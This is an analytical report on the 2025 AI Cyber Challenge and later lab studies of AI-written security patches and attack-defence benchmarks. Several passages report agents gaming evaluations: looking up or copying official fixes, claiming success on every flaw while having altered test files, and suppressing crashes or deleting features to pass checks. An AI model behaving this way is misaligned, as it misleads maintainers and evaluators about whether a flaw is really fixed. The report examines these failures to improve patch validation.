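| Buttercup | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
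| FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Only 27 points of Atlantis's 173-point lead over Buttercup came from proofs. Patches contributed 70, and bundles, which mostly linked a proof to its patch, contributed 71. The main reason for the lead was that Atlantis kept working while its closest rivals stopped, so these figures don't necessarily show that it was much better at repair.

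The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup was competitive until the third phase and RoboDuck until the fourth, after which their scores barely moved. Zhang and colleagues think a Wireshark challenge in the third phase most likely triggered this. Its 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each once compiled, nearly a terabyte together, which was enough to fill the disks of a system that did not manage its storage carefully. RoboDuck may also have failed to clean up after finished work, since its logs recorded language-model activity on first-phase challenges during the third phase. These explanations are uncertain because the teams sent the organisers only part of their logs.

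Three other systems lost points because of their own faults. Lacrosse stopped when the machine that scheduled its work ran out of memory. By then it had produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. BugBuster had the second-highest score for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted patches. Artiphishell's team reported several problems, including a wrongly configured budget for language models. The system spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available for the models.

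Atlantis failed without warning on every challenge based on poi, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. Before the final, Atlantis had a rule against patching any file with "fuzz" in its path, to keep it from "repairing" a harness instead of the project. Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta discovered that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, so the rule would have stopped Atlantis from patching anything in them. The team fixed the rule in time, and later found that none of the scored projects had such a name.

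Team Atlanta attributes the reliability of Atlantis to its design as several largely independent systems, so that one could fail without stopping the others. The results fit that explanation, but Atlantis also spent far more than its rivals and was one of the larger research efforts. It gained most of its advantage from the third phase onwards, when many of the flaws were in Wireshark. According to the organisers' notes, the Wireshark flaws tested repairing flaws and recognising duplicates more than finding obscure ones. Staying in operation was therefore worth many points, and the final ranking is a poor guide to which techniques were best.

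Buttercup finished second, ahead of RoboDuck, because its submissions were more accurate. Without penalties, RoboDuck would have scored 227.0 points and Buttercup 220.0, but RoboDuck lost 16.3 points to inaccurate submissions while Buttercup lost 0.6. Finishing third instead of second cost Theori, the team behind RoboDuck, $1.5 million in prize money.

The bug reports made little difference to the ranking. BugBuster judged ten of the 13 reports correctly, and Artiphishell judged nine correctly. Atlantis wrongly confirmed two of the five false reports because its proofs seemed to match them.

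### How many patches were right

Zhang and colleagues report how many of each team's submissions counted and what percentage of those were accurate. Multiplying the two gives the number of correct submissions. Some of the proofs were for zero-days.

| System | Correct proofs | Patches counted | Correct patches | Patch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 43 | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 28 | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
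| RoboDuck | 34 | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Artiphishell | 28 | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| BugBuster | 41 | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

Of the seven systems' 202 patches, 99 (49%) were correct. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain produced most of the incorrect ones, mainly in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two systems generated many patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Both also submitted patches without proofs, and three of RoboDuck's were correct, according to Team Atlanta.

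Artiphishell's 100% accuracy comes from only 11 patches. Its cautious checks would have removed many bad patches, and it may have attempted easier flaws than its rivals. RoboDuck got nearly twice as many patches right despite its low accuracy. A maintainer might still prefer Artiphishell, because someone would have had to read and reject RoboDuck's 43 incorrect patches.

Zhang and colleagues use the 16% to 21% of patches that failed for Atlantis and Buttercup to measure how often good systems misunderstand a flaw, but that figure could be too high or too low. The contest also counted a patch as inaccurate if it did not build or if a better patch covered the same flaw, and neither failure would mislead a maintainer for long. A patch that stopped every available proof could still have damaged a feature that the tests did not cover.

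The bundles are separate evidence that repair was the weak point. The teams got 91 of 99 bundles right. Of the eight failures, seven contained a patch that did not work and one linked items that did not belong together.

Systems with accurate patches tended to check them against several proofs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model review the result. These checks probably helped, but the systems differed in too many other ways for the contest to measure how much.

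### Flaws that nobody found or fixed

After the final, curl's lead developer examined the flaws planted in its code and thought them easy to find, calling them "rather straight forward". *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post on the developer's blog, describes one that is almost identical to the caption example, in which new code copies a line from a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. Another looked up the current second in a table with no entry for a leap second. Three more were in code for invented network protocols, one called "totallyfineprotocl", and made the program use a memory address of zero. The post suggested that future contests should make the flaws harder, but noted that other projects might have had harder ones.

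The systems nevertheless missed two of the three flaws in the invented protocols. The faulty lines were simple but hard to trigger, because an input had to go through a series of transformations before reaching them. One flaw required the attacker to reverse a sequence of bit operations, and the other required data encrypted with the AES cipher and then encoded as text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors by language models, which accumulate over such a sequence until the final input is wrong.

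Language models did help with many less elaborate barriers. When Zhang and colleagues later reran ordinary fuzzing on the challenges, it missed 22 flaws that the contest systems had found, 15 of them in challenges about a specific change to the code. Triggering some of these flaws required a valid spreadsheet or PDF, which random changes to a file seldom produce. Others required compressed data or text that matched a pattern, and the model could read the requirement in the code and meet it.

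The systems failed on one harness for pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, for a different reason. The harness contained six flaws that made the program run too long or use too much memory. Crash reports for timeouts look nearly the same whatever the cause, so systems that removed duplicates tended to treat different flaws as one. An easily triggered timeout also kept stopping the fuzzer before it reached flaws deeper in the code. A person might have temporarily patched the first flaw and kept searching, but no system tried this.

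Other systems found valid proofs and discarded them. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only when the same input ran twice. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once, got no crash and threw it away. Five overflows in shadowsocks-libev, a program that encrypts internet traffic, were in the same function and differed only in their line numbers, so several systems wrongly treated them as a single flaw. This affected repair less, because a patch that fixed the repeated error throughout the function also fixed flaws the system had not separately proved.

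Seven Java flaws, four of them endless loops, remained unpatched both in the final and in later laboratory attempts. A buffer overflow usually produces a crash report that identifies the faulty line or one near it, but a timeout gives little indication of why the program didn't stop. One of the three unpatched flaws in poi was a text pattern that took extremely long to check against certain inputs. The systems triggered it, but repairing it meant working out which inputs were slow and rewriting the pattern so that it still accepted the right text.

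Slow builds could also stop a system from making a repair it was otherwise capable of. Atlantis limited its work on each flaw to 30 minutes so that it could handle dozens of flaws at once. For one Wireshark flaw, compiling the program took most of that time, and Atlantis produced no patch. One of its agents later fixed the flaw in the laboratory.

### What 45 minutes and $152 leave out

DARPA reported that the teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. This average covers only submitted patches, so flaws the systems failed to repair do not raise it. The rules also rewarded speed, and most teams submitted most of their work in the first quarter of the time available. Buttercup and FuzzingBrain each scored on a challenge in under five minutes.

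A system can use a lot of computing in 45 minutes, about 2,250 core-hours at the rate Atlantis planned for a six-hour challenge. The measurement also ends when the system submits its patch, before a maintainer has looked at it.

The seven teams spent about $359,000 during the final, including $82,000 on 1.9 million requests to language models. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 "per competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. The slides define the unit differently, as one successful proof, patch, bundle or judgement of a bug report, so a system that found a flaw, patched it and linked the two would have three successes.

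Even that definition does not fully explain the $152 figure. At that rate, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the teams made only about 430 accurate submissions, or roughly $835 each. Repeated proofs probably account for most of the difference, since Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 for one flaw.

The cost per correct patch is more useful to someone who wants software repaired. Each figure below is a system's total spending, including what it spent searching for flaws, divided by its number of correct patches.

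| System | Spent on language models | Total spent | Cost per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $29,400 | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Buttercup | $21,100 | $39,600 | $2,100 |
| RoboDuck | $11,500 | $31,800 | $1,600 |
| FuzzingBrain | $12,200 | $75,400 | $5,400 |
| Artiphishell | $2,900 | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| BugBuster | $1,100 | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $600 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

RoboDuck was the cheapest on this measure and had the lowest cost per point, which Trail of Bits calculated as $151, compared with $263 for Atlantis. These comparisons favour systems that stopped early, because their spending stopped too. For the same reason, the close match between language-model spending and final rank does not show that spending more would have raised a system's score.

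These figures exclude the two years of engineering before the final, the organisers' work preparing harnesses and tests, and the time a maintainer would need to review the 99 correct and 103 incorrect patches.

### The gap between found and patched

The systems left 20 planted flaws unpatched in the final. They never found nine of these, and they found the other 11 but did not patch them successfully. Most repairs started from a proof that the flaw could be triggered, and only three of the seven systems ever tried to patch a flaw without one. The other four did not try to repair flaws they could not trigger. Because the systems did not attempt both tasks on the same flaws, the gap between the 86% of flaws found and the 68% patched does not measure the difficulty of repair.

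If the organisers had given the systems proofs of the nine undiscovered flaws, the systems might have patched none of them or all nine. Their overall repair rate could therefore have been anywhere from 68% to 83%, and the contest results cannot narrow that range.

The 80% repair rate counts only discovered flaws, so it leaves out the ones that were hardest to find. Many of those were probably hard to repair as well. A buffer overflow that stops the program at the faulty line is easy to detect, and the crash report shows where to begin the repair. An endless loop in pdfbox was hard to distinguish from its neighbours and gave the patching agent little information. Easy flaws like the overflow raise both the discovery rate and the repair rate, but a hard flaw that goes undiscovered lowers only the discovery rate.

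Between the semifinal and the final, the share of all planted flaws that systems patched rose by a factor of 2.7, from 25% to 68%. Most of this apparent improvement in repair came from finding more flaws. Discovery rose by a factor of 2.3, while the share of discovered flaws that systems patched rose by a factor of only 1.2, from 68% to 80%. Even that smaller improvement is uncertain, since two or three more patches in the semifinal would have brought its rate to about 80%.

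The gap between proofs and correct patches was often much wider for individual systems. Atlantis had 31 correct patches for 43 proofs, Artiphishell 11 for 28, and BugBuster 3 for 41. These figures only approximate repair rates, because one patch can fix several flaws, and BugBuster's mostly reflects its submission bug. But they show that the joint rate of 80% depended on different systems repairing different flaws.

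Discovering a flaw also meant causing a crash, which is often easier than carrying out an attack. In 2016 Mechanical Phish found promising crashes in more than 40 programs and produced exploits for 15. At the same proportion, the 54 flaws discovered in 2025 would have led to about 20 working attacks, fewer than half the number of flaws patched. The kinds of flaw were so different, however, that there is little reason to expect exactly that proportion. An input that makes a Java program run an operating-system command is already close to an attack, whereas using an overflow in C to take control of a modern computer can take far more work.

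## Laboratory tests of machine-written patches

Most systems in the contest tried to repair a flaw only after finding it themselves, so the results mix skill at finding flaws with skill at repairing them. A laboratory test can give every patching agent a proof of the flaw and measure repair alone. Researchers can also read the patches afterwards, and have found many that pass every automatic check but are still wrong.

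### The contest's flaws again

Zhang and colleagues tested simple, widely available tools on the 63 flaws from the 2025 final. To find the flaws, they used ordinary parallel fuzzing, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours per run. They fuzzed only the harnesses that could reach a flaw, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs triggered it. The fuzzer found 34 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The Java programs often required structured input such as XML, and their ready-made sample inputs were poorer. Many of the Java flaws also made the program run endlessly or exhaust its memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

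Of the 22 flaws that the finalists found and this fuzzing missed, eight were in C and 14 in Java. Since the finalists found 54 in all, together they must have missed only two of the 34 that the fuzzer found. Individual systems missed more of these easier flaws, mostly for mundane reasons. For example, the pdfbox challenges downloaded their own copy of the fuzzer Jazzer and so bypassed the one the systems had installed. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d showed up only with a particular sanitizer, and Buttercup was the only finalist to handle it.

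Zhang and colleagues tested repair with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a basic security-patching agent that was also part of Atlantis. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and received a working proof of each flaw and the crash report. Each agent ran three times on every flaw. Two reviewers independently read each patch that built, stopped the proof from working and passed the project's tests.

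| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Rejected by reviewers | Correctly patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (45.6%) | 31 |

Based on the automatic checks alone, the repair rates would have been 84% for Claude Code and 90% for MultiRetrieval. The review lowered them to 52% and 49%, which put Claude Code ahead.

Together the agents correctly patched 36 flaws, including nine that no finalist had patched. The finalists had patched 16 that neither agent could. The tools of 2025 could therefore patch at least 52 of the 63 flaws, compared with the 43 patched in the contest. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied these basic techniques reliably under contest conditions would have finished in the top three.

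Contest conditions were harder than laboratory ones because the competing systems also had to find the flaws, recognise duplicates and share machines among dozens of jobs. Kim and colleagues report that the patching part of Atlantis repaired 84 of 92 flaws in their own tests but 31 of 43 in the final.

### How a patch can be wrong

Reviewers rejected patches for a few recurring reasons. Some patches did not fix the actual cause of the flaw. Several flaws in pdfbox were endless loops, and the agents often just limited the number of repetitions. The program then stopped, but the mistake that had kept the loop going remained.

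Other patches were incomplete. The networking library mongoose has a large file that combines the code of many smaller ones. The crash reports listed only the smaller files, so the agents fixed the bug there and left it in the combined file.

A patch can also remove the flaw but damage something else. In the image library libavif, one patch stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion uses neighbouring pixels and the patch mishandled them. A patch for systemd deleted a command that released memory, so the program leaked memory instead.

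Some errors came from not knowing how a project works. Wireshark's code has one value for the length stated in a network packet and another for the length that Wireshark has verified. Some patches relied on the stated length, which an attacker can set to anything.

In February 2026, Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* tested newer models on the same 63 flaws, using ten combinations of four coding agents with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36. Even for the best, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance, but the improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 33 is clear.

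The team read all 630 patches and sorted the 145 that passed the checks but were wrong. Some patches count in more than one row.

| Kind of error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 | The function now returns early and skips later work |
| Treats the symptom | 38 | A larger buffer hides a mistake in calculating its size |
| Adds too weak a check | 28 | A limit on memory requests still permits enormous ones |
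| Uses the wrong function or type | 15 | The patch trusts a packet's claimed length |
| Uses the wrong security strategy | 15 | In the logging library Log4j, the patch restricts a dangerous lookup feature that it should disable |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch is reasonable but imperfect |

No simple rule can separate good patches from bad ones, because the same edit can fix one flaw and not another. Enlarging the buffer correctly repaired the caption flaw, but where a program miscalculates the size, a larger buffer leaves the miscalculation in place.

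A patch with a weak check may still let an attacker in, while one that breaks a feature can close the flaw completely and harm only the users who needed that feature.

### The maintainers' own tests

Reading hundreds of patches is slow. A faster way to judge them is to run the tests that maintainers often add to a project when they fix a flaw. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) of Northwestern University did this in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* for 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects. Of these bugs, 62 came from Go projects, 25 from C or C++ projects and 25 from Rust projects.

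One bug was in `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two end points. A mistake in checking the types of the end points made PHP treat some of them as text when they were not, and crash. The maintainers corrected the check. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-written patch that instead raises an error unless both end points are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's older tests. But `range()` is supposed to accept a number paired with text containing a number, such as 9.9 and '0', and count down from one to the other. The machine-written patch fails the maintainers' new test, which checks this case.

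Le and colleagues ran three generations of Anthropic's models in the open-source coding agent OpenCode.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the maintainers' new tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

About 95% or more of each model's patches passed the projects' older tests, so those tests were almost no help in telling the patches apart. This weakens any result that rests on a project's existing tests, including results from the contest's automatic checks.

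Yu and colleagues had found a similar gap in March when they tested the patching systems PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent on 209 flaws from 20 projects. More than 40% of the patches that passed the basic checks failed the maintainers' new tests. The two studies are not fully independent, because Shi and Xing worked on both.

A patch can fail a maintainer's test and still close the flaw, as the rejected PHP patch does. A test may also accept only one design when another would work, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that some are too narrow. A patch can also pass the new tests and still be inadequate. When Yu and colleagues compared the passing patches with the maintainers' own, a little over 70% were equivalent. The 61% for Opus 4.7 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often it did what the maintainers wanted, but not of how often it stopped attackers.

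### Hints, leaks and scoring errors

A patching score also depends on the instructions the agent is given at the start. When Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 instructions for building and testing each project, it stopped the crash for 23 of the 25 C and C++ bugs, up from 18 without them. The number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from seven to nine. The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust, where nearly every project builds with the same standard commands.

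Readable proofs also helped the model stop crashes more than they improved the quality of its repairs. The proofs for the Go bugs were short programs that showed which function to call and how. With them, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 95.2% of the crashes instead of 69.4%, but its success rate on the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

Some agents found the answers, as Le and colleagues showed in separate runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. With web search, the agent fetched the official fix for a file-compression package within its first four actions and later cited the page. Given the full change history of a package that cleans up web pages, it found an earlier fix for a related bug and copied it almost line by line. In another run, it read a configuration file that pointed to the official patch, then made identical edits.

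Le and colleagues point out that a good human developer would search a project's history. The fault was in the test, which was supposed to measure whether the agent could work out a repair, so they removed the history and blocked the web tools for their main results. *CWE-bench* (2026) goes further by planting new flaws in real projects, so that no published fix exists, and blocking all network access except to the model.

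Testing errors can also make an agent look worse than it is. In one case, Claude Code correctly repaired a flaw in the web framework Fiber and added its own test. The maintainers' test changed the same file, so the two versions conflicted and the scoring program recorded a failure.

The official fix may also have been in a model's training data. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in an existing collection of 300 publicly known flaws. About 22% of the patches by OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol closely resembled the official ones, as did about 28% of those by Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Resemblance does not prove that a patch came from training data, because a flaw such as a missing length check may have only a few sensible repairs. But it is a reason to trust scores on old, public flaws less than scores on new ones.

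### Recent and complex flaws

Mierczuk and colleagues avoided testing models on fixes already in their training data by choosing six serious flaws that became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. The flaws were in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim and three other open-source programs. The researchers chose only flaws whose official fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

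ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches. Depending on the run, they had a single attempt, could retry with a checker's help, or could explore freely. The researchers also varied the instructions and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried developer might. Both models graded every patch, and people examined the patches whose grades differed. The main results exclude attempts in which a model looked up the official fix.

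Mierczuk and colleagues predicted before the tests that the models would fail to fix a flaw, or create a new one, more than 30% of the time. The results were worse than they expected. They concluded that highly automated patching is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or add one than to fix the known flaw properly. The title of Bressers's (2026) interview with one of the three researchers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, puts the failure rate at about half.

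Six flaws are a very small sample, and the researchers picked them for their complexity. Repeating the test many times shows how reliably the models handle those six, but gives little evidence about other flaws. Models that grade patches may overlook the same mistakes as models that write them. All three researchers work for 1Password, a security vendor with a commercial interest in how companies see such risks. They have released their testing software, so others can repeat the work.

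Shen and colleagues ran a much larger test of difficult repairs, using 213 C and C++ flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. After they moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, almost no patches resembled the official ones.

A flaw in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language, shows why such cases are hard. The code that prepares a function's arguments sometimes failed to pack a long list of them into an array, and the code that reads the arguments crashed because it expected one. The maintainers corrected the packing. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which protected one of the functions that read arguments but left others exposed.

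To catch patches like this, Shen and colleagues used fuzzing to generate more inputs that triggered the same flaw. They also ran harmless inputs through each patched program and compared its output with that of a correctly repaired version.

| Agent and model | Stopped the known crash | Also stopped related crashes | Correct: also kept intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
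| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

For 67 of the flaws, none of the 11 agents that Shen and colleagues tested could produce a correct repair. Raising the spending limit for Codex from $5 to $25 per flaw increased its success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

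These rates should be lower than those for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues left out the cases where the crash report shows where to make the repair. Results for *Prism* (2026), another patching system, suggest the size of the effect. It fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge: 64 of the 71 whose repair location appeared in the crash report (90%), and 13 of the 21 whose location did not (62%).

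### Specialised systems and general coding agents

By 2026, the contest's purpose-built systems were no longer the best at repair. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from the contest's collection, each introduced by a recent code change. The researchers are from Texas A&M University, whose team built FuzzingBrain, the study's example of a design with a fixed sequence of steps.

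| Design | Repaired with GPT-5 | Repaired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 12 | 10 |
| One patching agent | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialised patching agents | 13 | 8 |
| General coding agent (Claude Code) | Not tested | 16 |

Claude Code did best, but it cost more than the others because its model generated far more text. It reported success on all 19 flaws, but when Xu and colleagues ran the tests themselves, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had altered the test files.

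One of its failures was an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The code that counted the colons in a server's address restarted its search from the beginning each time, so it kept finding the same colon. Claude Code made one change and stopped before checking it against every proof. The group of specialised agents with GPT-5 fixed the flaw by making each search continue from the last colon.

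Xu and colleagues counted a repair as successful if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Their 16 out of 19 is therefore comparable with the 53 out of 63 that Claude Code achieved before human review in the earlier test, not with the 33 that were right. The lead over the best specialised design is only three repairs, in a sample of 19 flaws.

Xu and colleagues concluded that a system's design matters more than its model, while Team Atlanta concluded the opposite. The findings are compatible because Team Atlanta compared four general coding agents that work in similar ways, whereas Xu and colleagues compared very different designs using two strong models. Both sets of results suggest giving a good model general tools and few restrictions.

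Shen and colleagues found similar results. Buttercup and RoboDuck did much worse than Codex with the same model, and Atlantis also did worse despite a budget four times as large. Shen and colleagues partly blame rules that had made up for the weaknesses of older models. For example, one of Atlantis's agents could change only one function per patch, and RoboDuck sometimes stopped entirely when a patch failed to apply. These tests did not measure the contest systems' ability to find flaws, which was much of what their teams had built them to do.

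### Why stopping the crash is not enough

A patching agent can usually rerun the input that triggers the crash after every edit, so the quickest way to succeed is often to block that input's path near the crash. In the earlier collection of 300 flaws, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol often did this even when the official fix was elsewhere, changing a function named in the crash report in 64% of those cases.

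A patch can also stop a bug by deleting a feature. In the network-traffic library nDPI, Buttercup prevented an overflow by removing the entire block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

Across the 11 agents studied by Shen and colleagues, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the known crash, but only 45.3% were correct. Judged by the crash test alone, the agents looked 1.83 times as successful as they were. The test also failed to show improvement between models. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5 in the same coding agent, the share of patches that stopped the crash hardly changed, even though the share that were correct rose by 16 percentage points. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, advises anyone buying a patching tool to ask whether its score includes tests written by the maintainers.

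The crash test is especially misleading when used to compare discovery with repair. One input that triggers a crash is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but a patch has to work for every input, and stopping one crash is weak evidence that it does. If discovery and repair both score 90% on such a test, the discovery score is reliable, but the repair score may include patches that fail on other inputs.

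In the model of attackers and patchers with equal tools, the choice of test changes the estimate of f, the share of flaws found by the patcher for which a correct fix is installed in time. For Codex on the 213 difficult flaws, f could be as high as 0.97 based on the crash test alone. Under the stricter tests, it is at most 0.82 if users accept patches that damage other features, and 0.59 if they do not. These limits assume that nobody catches and replaces the bad patches.

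Better checks can catch many bad patches. Shen and colleagues compared the programs' output on harmless inputs and, for about 8% of the flaws on average, found faults in patches that had passed every other check. They read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison, and all were wrong. However, about 7% of the Codex and Atlantis patches that passed every check still left part of the flaw's cause unrepaired.

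The comparison needs a correctly repaired program, which nobody has when a flaw is new. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the original instead. This would expose a patch that disables a working feature, but it would not show whether the behaviour that the repair is supposed to change is now correct.

Another approach is to produce several patches and choose among them. Team Atlanta asked GPT-5.3 Codex to pick the best from several agents' patches that had all passed the automatic checks. Its choices generally matched or beat the best single agent's patches, and using more than three candidates did not reliably improve the results. Team Atlanta thinks a clean repair is easy to spot next to one that only suppresses the crash.

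In the first rerun of the contest's flaws, human reviewers caught the faults that automatic checks missed, but their time cost more than the model did. The two agents' use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $341 in total, and reviewing the agents' patches took two person-weeks.

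## Experiments that set attack and repair side by side

Those laboratory tests did not include an attacker. Other researchers have tested comparable AI agents on both attack and repair, which the 2025 contest did not do. Their results range from a large lead for repair to a large lead for attack, partly because the experiments differed in what they counted as defence and what each side knew at the start.

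### The same flaws, attacked and repaired

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses tests built from 40 bug-bounty cases in 25 real systems, with awards from $10 to $30,485. In one case, a user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it.

Each case became three tasks, called Detect, Exploit and Patch. In Detect, an agent received the code and a running copy of the system, and had to find a flaw and demonstrate it with a working attack. In Exploit, it also received a description of one flaw and had to achieve a stated result, such as deleting a particular project. In Patch, it received the description and had to change the code so that a prepared attack failed while the system's tests and health checks still passed. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

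| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
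| Custom agent, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

The three commercial coding agents look much better at repair than at attack, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Codex with o3 was tested on 40 flaws, which gives 95% intervals of about 33% to 63% for its success rate at attack and 77% to 96% at repair. But o3 had almost equal rates in the custom agent, which could only issue typed commands. Switching agents changed o3's patch rate by 55 percentage points and its exploit rate by ten. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents' tools for reading and editing files help with patches but do little for attacks.

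Safety rules may also have widened the gap. Codex with o3 refused to continue 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.37% for the custom agent with the same model. Codex seemed to favour defence, but if most of its refusals came during attack tasks, they lowered its attack rate, and a real attacker would look for a model that did not refuse.

The bounty money is harder to interpret. The eight agents' patches were worth $69,508 and their discoveries $9,700, but these totals count the same flaw again for every agent that solved it. A few flaws with large bounties also account for much of the money. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned $11,285 for 24 patches, while the one with GPT-4.1 earned $4,420 for 20. The scheme assigns no dollar value to attacks, because a bounty does not measure what a break-in would cost its victims.

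Discovery was by far the hardest task. When the agents learned only the general category of the weakness, the value of their discoveries nearly doubled, to $18,705. EVMbench is a similar test on 120 flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain). *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the test's makers also named discovery as the main bottleneck, ahead of repair and of carrying out the attack.

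A patcher, like an attacker, usually has to find the flaw first. Codex with o3 attacked successfully from scratch in 12.5% of cases. If it had needed to make the same discoveries before patching, and had then fixed 90% of the flaws it found, it would have repaired about 11%. This estimate is rough, since a patcher can fix a flaw without building an attack, but most of repair's apparent lead disappears when both sides start with no information.

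### Attack and defence at the same time

The prepared attacks in *BountyBench* never adapted to a patch, and nobody attacked while the agents worked. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 attack-and-defence capture-the-flag matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent attacking the rival's machine and another defending its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

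An attack succeeded if the agent got into the rival's machine, for example by running code there or logging in. Attacks succeeded for 13 of the 46 teams, or 28.3%. The defence rate depends on how defence is defined. The first three rows below are the researchers' own, and the fourth follows from the attack count.

| What counts as defence | Teams, of 46 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40% to 68% |
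| Fixing a flaw and keeping the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 14% to 38% |
| Doing both and keeping the rival out | 7 | 15.2% | 8% to 28% |
| Keeping the rival out, with or without a patch | 33 | 71.7% | 58% to 83% |

Defence beat attack under the first definition, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Attack was slightly ahead under the second and third, but not significantly. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near parity, which is a stronger claim than the data support, because under the second definition attack could plausibly lead by as much as 22 percentage points or trail by as much as 14. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because both teams in a match faced the same machine. In six of the 23 matches, neither team got in or patched anything.

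Defence looks best under the fourth definition, but that definition also counts it as a defensive success when attackers fail through their own incompetence. Hack The Box did not supply a list of each machine's flaws, and in a few cases the researchers could not tell whether a good defence had stopped an attack or the attacker had never found a way in.

Fixing a flaw did not reliably keep intruders out. In the match records, rivals got into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and five of the 21 others (24%). Some of the rivals who got into patched machines may have done so before the patch or through a different flaw. Teams that patched also kept less of their availability score, averaging 76% against 84% for the others, partly because defenders often changed settings unrelated to the flaw.

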